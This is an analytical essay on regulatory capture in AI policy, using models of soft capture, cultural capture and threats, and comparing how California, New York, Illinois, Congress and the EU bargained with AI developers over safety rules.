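*A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) describes how a regulator and a firm can both gain from a less accurate report without making an agreement. As in Laffont and Tirole's model, legislators hire a regulator to find out something that only the firm knows. The regulator can investigate at its own expense or pass on a free but less accurate study from the firm. Legislators can see that they have received a report but not how good it is, so they pay the same for either. The regulator passes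 on the firm's study and keeps the money it would have spent investigating, while the firm benefits from the inaccuracy.

Agrell and Gautier's most extreme example is the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. In 1974 it relied on industry consultants, who estimated that a rule on vinyl chloride, a toxic chemical used in plastics, would cost $1 billion. The actual cost was between $228 million and $278 million. From 1971 to 2004 the number of workers the agency covered doubled to 115 million, while its staff fell from 2,300 to 2,100.

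The same thing could happen with AI tests. Suppose that half of all new models have a dangerous capability. The regulator's own tests cost it $5 million a year and detect 90% of dangerous models. The developer's evaluations cost the regulator nothing but detect only 60%, because the developer tries less hard to make its model misbehave. Neither set of tests raises false alarms. As before, restricting a model for a year costs the developer $100 million and prevents $300 million of harm if the model is dangerous. (All these figures are invented, and Agrell and Gautier's own model allows errors in both directions.)

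If the regulator relies on the developer's evaluations, it saves $5 million and the developer avoids restrictions that would cost it an average of $15 million a year. The public suffers $45 million of extra harm, so society loses $30 million a year.

Legislators who understand this may still tolerate it. They could abolish the testing office and restrict every model, which would be worth $50 million a year to society. Keeping the office and its weak reports is worth $55 million a year after paying its budget. They could also pay the regulator a bonus for each danger it finds, so that it prefers its own tests. But the bonus would have to cover the cost of testing and outbid a developer with a dangerous model, which would now have a reason to offer a bribe. If half of any bribe is lost in the transfer, the bonus comes to about $83 million per danger found, or $37.5 million a year on average.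 This option is then worth $52.5 million a year, so tolerating soft capture is the best of the three. The ranking depends on counting every dollar paid to the regulator as a loss, as Agrell and Gautier do.

A developer that can choose how thorough its evaluations are will make them just good enough that the legislators gain nothing by paying the bonus. In the invented example, the evaluations have to detect about 58% of dangerous models. If the regulator's own tests improved from 90% to 95%, the developer's evaluations would have to detect about 62%. A regulator's expertise is therefore useful even if the regulator never runs its own tests, because it forces the developer to supply better evidence.

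Legislators can avoid part of the problem by asking who ran the tests, but a regulator could run the developer's test suite on its own computers and call the results independent. Agrell and Gautier recommend examining the evidence behind regulators' decisions as well as their budgets. For AI, an assessor could count how often a regulator's findings rely on tests the regulator designed, and how often those findings contradict the developer's. The European unit, with 36 staff, has an obvious reason to rely on developers' results, though its size doesn't show that it does.

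### Outlook, status and social ties

In 2013 the legal scholar James Kwak described "cultural capture" in finance, where regulators came to identify with the industry they supervised. Officials are more likely to accept an argument from people they identify with, look up to or know socially. An official influenced this way believes their decision is right.

Seven of the 17 policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed were concerned about the role of status in AI policy. One said politicians like to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Another described executives who dismiss outside experts as out of date and claim that only people who build AI understand it. A third thought one executive had more say in several debates because of an unusually large number of personal relationships. But none of the 17 said that regulators identified with the AI industry the way Kwak described in finance.

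Officials may also listen to developers because developers know more. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing at which former officials working for a cryptocurrency exchange mixed useful information with points that suited the company. To separate the effect of status from that of knowledge, researchers could give officials the same written argument and randomly attribute it to a developer, a university or a safety group. The argument should cover a subject on which developers have no special knowledge, such as how a law would affect small businesses. If officials still found it more convincing under the developer's name, status would be the likely reason.

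Short tenure protects less against cultural capture than against collusion, because an official who is about to leave may still trust a friend's judgement.

### Threats that nobody carries out

Dal Bó and Di Tella (2003), in *Capture by Threat*, study interest groups that can harass policymakers. Without such groups, the wish for re-election leads policymakers to choose good policies. With them, even honest and able leaders sometimes choose bad ones. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006), in *Plata o Plomo?*, let groups combine threats with bribes. The title is Spanish for "silver or lead?", the choice that drug cartels gave Colombian officials, but the threat can also be a lawsuit or a smear campaign. An official gives in if

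payment + harm threatened ≥ the official's own cost of giving in.

In the earlier menu-auction example, the developer had to pay $30 million to get the testing rule relaxed. If it can threaten a hostile campaign that would hurt the policymaker as much as losing $20 million in contributions, the price falls to $10 million. If the campaign would hurt as much as losing $30 million, the developer pays nothing. These figures are invented too. The developer has to pay for the campaign only if the policymaker refuses, so a lack of spending doesn't show that there was no pressure.

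A few punishments can frighten many officials. In June 2002, the Colombian guerrilla group FARC demanded that 463 mayors resign. Within two months, two mayors were dead and 222 had resigned.

Punishing an official who has already refused costs the group money and doesn't change the decision, so officials have reason to doubt the threat. In the 2003 and 2006 models, officials believe the threat by assumption. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2005) show in *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* that officials might believe it because a group that will deal with more officials later can gain from a reputation for punishing refusals.

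Suppose a developer wants five states to relax the same rule, one after another, and each state's policymaker would normally charge $30 million. A hostile campaign would cost the developer $5 million and hurt its target as much as losing $30 million. At first the policymakers think there is a 10% chance that the developer would always punish a refusal. These figures are invented. In the model, the first three policymakers give in for nothing, the fourth for $12 million and the fifth for $27 million. The developer pays $39 million instead of $150 million and never runs a campaign.

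The price rises towards the end because the developer has fewer policymakers left to deter by punishing a refusal. It would not punish the fifth policymaker for refusing unless it is the kind that always punishes. Repeated dealing therefore makes a developer's threats more believable, just as it did for a regulator's threat of strict oversight. Frontier developers expect to be lobbying for many years, so their position is more like the developer's in the first state than in the fifth.

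Some officials cannot give in, perhaps because a court or a superior is watching, and the developer would have to punish them to protect its reputation. One hostile campaign followed by several unexplained relaxations of rules elsewhere would therefore fit the model well. Heavy election spending against one candidate could be a punishment of this kind, but an assessor would also need to show that other politicians then changed their positions.

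The best evidence on regulators comes from the electricity industry. The economist Clare Leaver found in 2002 that American states whose utility regulators served shorter terms held fewer reviews of companies' profits and had higher household electricity prices. Her explanation is that regulators worried about their next job avoid decisions that would provoke the company to criticise them publicly. But Agrell and Gautier point out that her findings also fit soft capture, since a regulator with little time may find it too hard to match the company's evidence. It is hard to tell from the electricity data whether fear or lack of time explains the pattern, but both are reasons not to rely on short terms to prevent capture.

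Threats can also discourage able people from becoming regulators. In Argentina, where banks found it easy to sue their regulators, the head of the central bank asked for legal immunity in 2002, partly because he was struggling to recruit good directors. He resigned after Congress refused. Immunity would also protect corrupt officials, and Dal Bó and colleagues expect it to reduce corruption only where courts are weak. If a developer sues AI evaluators over their findings, a government could instead pay their legal costs, without protecting them from prosecution for bribery.

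### Two studies of influence on AI policy

Wei and colleagues held their interviews in January and February 2024. Most of the experts worked in the United States, and none worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a table of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, industry influence on academic research in 10 and control of information in nine. Most of the experts did not think industry had captured American AI policy at that time, although many worried about its influence.

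These counts show what 17 well-placed people considered important, not how often each method worked. The table may also have prompted some answers. The interviews took place before most of the laws and agreements that an assessor would look at now.

The finding on agenda-setting matters for judging safety concessions. Some experts worried that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House's voluntary commitments of 2023 were setting the terms of later regulation. In the invented testing example, legislators might start from the developer's $20 million measure and never consider the $100 million rule. The concession would then do a lot of harm, even though the developer asked for nothing in return. But a voluntary policy can also show legislators that a strict measure is practical, which the ratchet effect depends on.

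In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (June 2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues drew up a list of 27 "capture mechanisms", ranging from lobbying and political donations to exaggerating what AI can do, and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. They took 25 of the articles from a collection researchers had made of articles that seemed relevant to capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories about AI regulation from around the time of three international AI summits.

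The numbers depend heavily on which articles the researchers chose. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group but only 3% of the Reuters stories. The coding also required a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately, and they picked exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and entirely different ones for 35. They then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels, which made the labelling more careful, but another team might well have chosen different labels.

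Coding news reports can show which tactics and arguments journalists write about, and which appear together. For example, 16 of the 100 articles contained the claim that regulation stifles innovation. Coding cannot show that a tactic changed a decision or that the public lost as a result. Birhane and colleagues say that their study doesn't measure how much capture occurs or what effect the mechanisms have. Their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency therefore goes well beyond their data. A study of news reports would also tend to miss cases where a regulator quietly copies a developer's evidence or gives in to a private threat.

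### Do safety rules protect the largest developers?

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in 2026 that safety advocates may unintentionally help large developers capture regulators. It applied the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", in which Baptists support a ban on selling alcohol for moral reasons and bootleggers support it because it removes their legal competitors. In AI, safety advocates would be the Baptists who make strict rules respectable, and established companies would get the barrier to newcomers that Stigler described.

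R Street thinks competition gives developers a strong motive for capture. Five or six companies have taken turns at the technological frontier, about ten more are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by around 80% since 2023. Companies under that much pressure might well want the state to shut out newcomers.

A motive isn't evidence that they have done so. In the interviews by Wei and colleagues, most experts feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed the use of regulation to affect competition. One of those three doubted that rules could add much of a barrier when training a model costs a billion dollars. That point is weaker for companies that adapt existing models, since they can enter the market for much less. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, which is the reverse of what bootleggers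 would do.

Legislators can also exempt small companies. California's law on safety frameworks, for example, puts its heaviest duties on the largest developers. If the hypothetical testing rule applied only to them, it would cost established companies $100 million a year and newcomers nothing. A large developer's reaction to such an exemption would be a good test of R Street's suspicion. A company that wants protection from rivals should fight the exemption much harder than one that wants safety, which should have little objection to sparing firms whose models pose no serious danger.

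Even a rule that helps large developers can be worth having. The invented testing rule is worth $200 million a year to society, so it would be harmful only if the loss of competition cost more than that. R Street would prefer private bodies to set and enforce standards, and it expects competition between them to keep them honest. The Gujarat experiment is a reason to doubt that, because auditors who competed for plants' business reported false results.

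AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* criticises the safety movement for a different reason. It argues that governments' interest in extreme risks brought them closer to technology companies, and that most of the resulting safety efforts were voluntary. If R Street is right, safety advocacy should lead to strict rules that large developers welcome, whereas AI Now's argument implies soft measures that the industry helps to run. The White House's voluntary testing framework and accord fit AI Now's account better, but the government might have chosen voluntary measures even without hearing from safety advocates.

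### A checklist for claims of capture

Carpenter and Moss's standard of evidence can be turned into five questions.

| Question | Evidence that would count | Evidence that is too weak |
|---|---|---|
| What would have served the public? | A benchmark that critics could show to be wrong | The assessor dislikes the decision |
| Did policy move away from that and towards what the industry wanted? | Earlier drafts, votes or enforcement records | The rule is weak but always was |
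| What did the industry do? | Requests, threats or payments made before the change | A meeting whose content nobody knows |
| Can that explain much of the change? | Similar decisions without industry pressure, and reasons to reject other causes | The change came after the lobbying |
| Did the industry intend it? | Internal documents, or a request for that particular change | The industry profited |

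Bribes and threats can meet this standard if the documents survive, but cultural capture often cannot, because the industry may not have intended to influence the regulator. An assessor who finds that officials trusted developers too much should report that as influence and leave the question of intent open. For soft capture, the third question should also cover where the regulator's evidence came from, since a flattering evaluation can influence a regulator as much as lobbying can.

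The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. It is a useful test case because its drafters produced several versions. According to Birhane and colleagues, the drafters weakened the code at each stage until protections for human rights became optional.

One of the AI Act's stated purposes is to protect fundamental rights, which can serve as a benchmark. An assessor could argue that developers should therefore have to check their models for risks to those rights. Critics could refute this by showing that such checks find little or that other laws already deal with the same risks. The successive drafts are good evidence of a shift away from the benchmark. Developers probably welcomed having one fewer duty, but their written comments on the drafts would be better evidence of what they wanted.

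The industry's role is harder to establish. Companies took part in the drafting, so they had an opportunity to influence it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, says documents it obtained show that years of pressure from technology companies pushed human rights aside in EU rules on AI. That makes industry influence more plausible, but the claim is about the rules in general. The assessor would need evidence that a developer asked for these particular protections to be made optional before the drafters made them so.

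Other possible causes are that the drafters thought risks to human rights were too hard to measure, or that officials wanted to attract investment. Birhane and colleagues mention that German authorities discussed withdrawing laws to remain attractive to technology companies, so governments can have such motives of their own. To separate the causes, an assessor could look at other duties that developers opposed just as strongly but that officials had no independent reason to drop. If the drafters kept those duties, industry pressure alone probably does not explain the change. If they dropped them too, the case for capture is much stronger, and the assessor should then look for internal company documents that show intent.

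## Pricing the bargains over American state laws

American state bills are easier to study than the European code of practice because legislatures publish every version along with the votes. Since 2024, California, New York and Illinois have negotiated similar laws with the same few developers. An assessor can therefore record what each side gave up in each round and check whether safety concessions brought less in return over time.

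### How to keep the ledger

For each bill, the assessor records what the first version required, what legislators removed, which duties developers accepted, which developers changed position and what they got in return. The best sources are bill texts, veto and signing messages, and the companies' own letters. Summaries are often wrong. Legislators removed a state commission from SB 813, a California bill on AI auditors, sixteen days before it became law. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* still reports that the law creates the commission. The summary on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) makes the same mistake, although the correct text appears further down the page.

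The assessor needs the date of each endorsement to match it to a version of the bill. Trade associations need their own entries because an association may oppose a bill that one of its members supports. The ledger should exclude anything a developer was already doing.

The public's loss from a bargain is the hardest item to estimate. Comparing the final law with the first draft overstates the loss, because the first draft might never have passed. The assessor has to weight the draft's value by its chance of becoming law, as with the proposed testing rule discussed earlier.

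### Three rounds in California

SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have required developers of the most powerful models to assess their models' safety, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Governor Signs AI Governance Measures into Law* (2024). The bill would also have required yearly outside audits from 2026 and let the attorney general sue developers over serious harm.

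Legislators then replaced possible criminal penalties with civil ones and narrowed the attorney general's powers, according to TechYes' *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature*. Anthropic, which had criticised the bill and influenced the changes, now cautiously supported it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain, as THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports. OpenAI remained opposed. The changes had won legislators one developer's qualified support, but Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

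According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because he thought it was imprecise, focused on large models when small ones could pose similar risks, and ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. But a year later he signed SB 53, which also puts its main duties on the largest developers, so his objection to that focus cannot fully explain the veto. A better explanation is that SB 53 required much less. Wiener told NBC News, in *Anthropic backs California bill that would mandate AI transparency measures*, that SB 1047 had been more about liability and SB 53 was more about transparency. He had also modelled SB 53 on a report by the state's expert working group, which made it easier for Newsom to sign.

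SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, called a frontier AI framework. An earlier version would also have required them to hire an independent auditor every year and send the results to the attorney general, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026). Legislators removed that requirement. The maximum fine may also have fallen. eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* lists a maximum of $10 million in the version that Anthropic endorsed, while the signed law allows at most $1 million per violation.

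Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Meta called it a positive step, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. OpenAI had argued for national rules instead of state ones, but after the signing it described the law as a path towards harmonisation with the federal government if California implemented it correctly (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In return for the new duties, developers avoided audits and gained protection from conflicting local rules. The concession was modest for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because they already published frameworks and mainly gave up the freedom to ignore those frameworks without a fine.

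When SB 813 began in 2025, it openly offered AI developers legal protection in exchange for safety. The attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model then injured someone, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person could show otherwise. The successive versions on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators dropped the presumption and gave the task of approving auditors to a state commission, which would later also have set two levels of safety standards. They removed the commission and its standards on 24 August 2026.

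The law that Newsom signed on 9 September requires a state agency to decide by 2028 how it will approve "independent verification organisations", which assess the risks of AI systems, but developers do not have to hire one. AB 1405, which he signed the same day, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive.

Anthropic endorsed the two bills in August, and OpenAI announced its support hours before the signing. By then the Senate had approved the final text of SB 813 by 37 votes to none, so OpenAI's support is poor evidence of what it would have accepted earlier. The Business Software Alliance (2026), which lists OpenAI as a member, still opposed SB 813 on 25 August, although it welcomed the previous day's changes. It feared that voluntary audits would become expected in practice, because courts can take an audit into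 account when someone sues over harm.

A voluntary scheme is not yet a safety concession, but it could make one easier to obtain later. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups complained in a letter on AB 1405 that AI auditing hardly existed and had no proper standards. The Business Software Alliance argued that approving auditors was premature because California did not generally require audits. Legislators could never act if they had to satisfy both objections first. California now has a way of approving auditors, which should weaken the first objection when someone next proposes a compulsory audit.

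### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after legislators agreed to change it. She objected in her signing memorandum that the bill imposed broad duties without being specific enough (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

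The amended act takes effect in January 2027 and closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Legislators dropped the release ban. They also adopted California's definition of covered models, replacing a test based partly on spending more than $100 million to train a model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the new maximum fine at $1 million per violation. New York kept one stricter rule, which gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

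Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a clash between industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. Hochul presented the law as a common benchmark with California. A wish for uniform rules can explain the shared definitions, which let a company run one compliance programme for both states. It explains the lower fines less well, since a company doesn't need the same maximum fine everywhere to comply. Industry pressure is probably a better explanation for the fines.

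Published accounts disagree about whether New York also gave up an audit. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) argues that the state passed a requirement like Illinois's and then removed it after negotiations that industry heavily influenced. The Springfield Business Journal describes a single audit, when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to apply. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) finds no equivalent of Illinois's yearly audit in New York's law. An assessor should settle this by comparing the numbered versions of the bill, because an audit dropped before the legislature voted is a different concession from one the governor had removed afterwards.

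Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It largely copies California's law but also requires an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditor must describe any serious departures from the law, assess the developer's internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest. State officials can see the full report, and the developer must publish a summary. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California, Illinois bars local governments from making their own rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

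OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315 while the legislature was still considering it. TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. A more basic limit of the audit is that complying with the act mostly means following the developer's own framework. A vague framework is easier to follow than a precise one, so the audit gives developers a reason to promise less. This is a version of the ratchet effect, and an assessor can look for it by comparing frameworks published before and after 2028.

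| Bill | What large developers must do | What they gained | Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Nothing | Milder penalties, then no law at all | Anthropic moved to cautious support; OpenAI opposed it |
| SB 53, signed September 2025 | Publish and follow a framework; report serious incidents | No yearly audit; no conflicting local rules | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI gave qualified approval after the signing |
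| RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | No release ban; much lower fines | Both welcomed it when Hochul signed it |
| SB 315, signed July 2026 | Much the same as in California, plus a yearly audit | No audit before 2028; no local AI rules | Both supported it before it passed |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, signed September 2026 | Nothing | No state safety standards; no duty to hire an auditor | Anthropic endorsed them in August, OpenAI on the day of the signing |

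### Private overseers that developers choose

The California and Illinois laws borrow parts of an older proposal. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested that governments license private companies to regulate AI. The government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and private regulators get licences by showing that their methods can achieve those results. Every developer has to buy oversight from a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The government checks the regulators' performance and can withdraw their licences.

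Private regulators could pay for scarce technical experts and would compete to find cheaper ways of reaching the same level of safety. But they might also compete for customers by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to catch this by measuring results. That is feasible for common failures but much harder for catastrophes that may never happen, because a lenient private regulator and an excellent one would both report none for years.

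| | Must developers hire an overseer? | Does the government approve overseers? | What does the overseer check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark's proposal | Yes | Yes | Results that the government has set |
| SB 813 as introduced | No, but certification brought legal protection | Yes | The certifying body's own safety requirements |
| SB 813 as signed | No | Yes, under criteria due by 2028 | The risks of an AI system, by the overseer's own methods |
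| SB 315 | Yes, every year | No | Compliance with the law and the developer's framework |
| Federal draft of June 2026 | Yes, every six months | Yes | Compliance, and whether the framework is good enough |

California therefore approves overseers but does not require developers to hire them. Illinois does require developers to hire overseers, which need no approval. A developer could use a California-approved organisation for its Illinois audit, but even then, neither state would have set the safety results that Hadfield and Clark's proposal depends on.

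Under both state laws, the developer pays for its own assessment. SB 813 lets approved organisations charge the developer market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This condition prevents a developer from directly buying a favourable result, but not the leniency found in Gujarat among auditors whom the plants chose and paid. Payment can also be in kind. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits to investigate the Hugging Face breach, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on State Senator Jerry McNerney's website. The credits made an investigation of OpenAI partly dependent on the company's support, though they don't show that METR was lenient.

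Anthropic's June 2026 proposal deals with this better than SB 813 does. It would bar evaluators from having a financial interest in the developer, and it suggests government or pooled funding so that they don't depend on any one company. A developer that supports both may be accepting the weaker state law because it is what is available. The next audit bill would show whether the developer wants the stricter payment rules enough to lobby for them.

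### Attempts to override the states

A developer can fight each state bill separately or ask Congress to override them all, which resembles the choice described earlier between buying a waiver every year and changing the law. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz proposed denying federal funding to states that enforced AI laws during the next ten years. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this moratorium from a budget bill. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wrote in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025) that AI companies had lost a battle but were preparing for a bigger war. A second attempt, also attached to unrelated legislation, failed, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI*.

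President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Agencies had still not completed several of the order's steps by May 2026, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI but leave them general powers to protect children and consumers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

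In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have frozen state rules on AI development for three years. As a concession to the states' supporters, the largest developers would have to hire licensed auditors every six months during the freeze and face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The audit requirement would expire with the freeze unless Congress renewed it.

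The ten-year moratorium looks much closer to permanent relief from state rules than this draft's three-year freeze does. Suppose state rules would otherwise cost a developer the same amount every year forever, and its patience (the weight it gives each year relative to the year before) is 0.9, an invented value. The moratorium is then worth 65% as much to the developer as a permanent ban, and the freeze only 27%. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the relief on offer therefore shrank by more than half, while the federal safety duties attached to it went from none to audits twice a year.

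By December 2026, the proposed terms had become still worse for developers. Trahan was rewriting the bill, now called the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats will control both houses from January. If this version passed, developers would have to follow the federal rules everywhere and stricter state rules wherever they existed, almost the reverse of what the moratorium offered them.

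Developers may also want a national law for a better reason. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade association, said the real aim was a harmonised national approach, not overriding states for its own sake. Proposing a federal law as strict as Illinois's that also overrode all other states' laws could test this, because a company that mainly wants uniform rules should support it, while one that mainly wants relief from regulation should not. The industry's election spending showed that it is also divided over overriding state laws.

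Developers can also win relief one state at a time. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, which mainly concerned uses such as hiring and lending. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law removed many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may have caused the change without a judgment, much as a threatened campaign can work without any spending, but Colorado's legislators may have wanted to rewrite the law anyway.

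### Whether safety became cheaper

Critics can argue that developers supported these laws only after legislators removed the expensive parts, which describes SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 813 fairly well. None of the later laws revived the liability for serious harm that made SB 1047 so controversial, and liability may matter far more to developers than audits do. AnIntent, relaying another website, reports that OpenAI had backed a separate Illinois bill to protect developers from liability for catastrophic harm. This is weak evidence until someone confirms it from the state's records, but it suggests that an assessor should track liability separately.

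Supporters of the laws can reply that California's more modest law in 2025 made a stronger one possible in Illinois in 2026. Illinois's auditors need a framework to check, and SB 53 had already made the largest developers publish one. Less than a year after California dropped the idea of a compulsory audit, Illinois obtained one with the support of Anthropic and OpenAI. It gave them little in return beyond a late start and a ban on local rules. By this account, the concessions needed to win at least these two developers' support for an audit had shrunk.

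This is the best evidence in the ledger that repeated bargaining can produce more safety at lower cost, but it comes from a single law. The companies may also support that law because they expect to pay much less than the audits' full cost, since the audits don't start until 2028 and Congress could override them before then. That explanation will be much less plausible if Anthropic and OpenAI now support a federal law that leaves Illinois's audits in place.

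The companies may also have changed their minds about the risks. In 2024 Anthropic expected outside testing to become a legal requirement but wanted to experiment first. By June 2026 Amodei was calling for compulsory testing and the power to block dangerous models. Alarm about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model might explain some of the companies' support for SB 315. OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face breach in July, too late to explain that support, because Illinois's legislature had passed the bill in May.

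Five rounds in three states are too few to separate these causes. New York and Illinois copied California, so their laws are not independent tests of what developers will accept. Over the same two years, models became more capable and the threat of a federal override came and went. Nobody knows which stricter bills the governors would have signed, so any estimate of what the public gave up in each round is a guess.

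On the evidence so far, legislators have mostly won support by asking for less, with Illinois the exception. Utah could soon provide another case, because State Representative Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. If legislators added a yearly audit that began immediately and Anthropic and OpenAI still supported the bill, it would be hard to explain their support by the late start or the hope of an early override.

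## Pricing concessions under standing oversight in Brussels and Washington

State legislators bargain with developers over one bill at a time, while the European Commission and the US Commerce Department deal with the same companies again over almost every new model. The Commission can demand information and fine a developer that refuses. The US government mostly asks for cooperation, but in June 2026 it issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off two models for all users.

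### How the European code changed

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks. The code of practice describes one way to meet these duties. A developer that refuses to sign the code doesn't have to use its methods, but must still obey the Act and find another way to prove that it does.

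The Commission appointed independent experts to write the code. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version on 10 July 2025, two months after the legal deadline. Birhane and colleagues charge that human rights protections became optional, and this describes the March draft well. The first draft required developers to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but the March draft moved it to a list of risks they could choose from. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested.

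The final code requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks, but they do not have to test every model the code covers for discrimination.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained that developers had separate workshops with the code's drafters. The Commission presented the code as the work of 13 independent experts, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. That counters the suggestion that companies wrote the text, but not the complaint about unequal access. The developers objected that the code was too demanding. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe, and Meta refused to sign because it thought the code went beyond the Act.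 Their objections don't refute the charge that the code was weakened, since a company can win changes and still dislike what remains.

### What a signature earns

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, and the Commission can take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. The Commission warned that developers outside the code might receive more requests for information. It also promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment.

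The public gave up very little for these signatures. The Commission's promised year of good faith ended in August 2026, when its power to fine developers began, so the leniency covered a period in which it could not have fined anyone. The public may lose more later if officials check signatories less carefully. If the Commission asks Meta, which did not sign, many more questions than it asks Google about similar models, then signing reduces scrutiny. Whether that is harmful depends on how well the signatories keep to the code.

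### What the Omnibus was worth

The Omnibus delayed the duties for many high-risk uses by 16 months. If a duty costs a company the same amount every year forever, and the company values each year's cost at 90% of the previous year's (an invented figure), the delay is worth about 13% as much as a permanent repeal. On the same assumptions, the four extra months for marking synthetic content are worth about 3.5%, and the three-year freeze on state rules that Congress considered in June would be worth 27%.

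Postponing the Commission's powers over frontier models would have mattered more to their developers than any other relaxation, but the Omnibus did not do this. That is some evidence against the view that the largest developers dictated the package, although they may have focused their efforts on other parts of it.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. It can fine a developer that ignores such a request, answers it falsely or refuses to let officials evaluate a model. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected it to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January over their models' break-ins. Doing so would show that the Commission will use its powers against two companies that signed its code. Not doing so would be harder to interpret, because the companies might have given satisfactory answers.

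### What Washington asks developers for

Developers give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early access to their models, often with reduced safeguards, though no law requires it. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to build a wider voluntary scheme. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that in late May the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft after inviting top AI executives.

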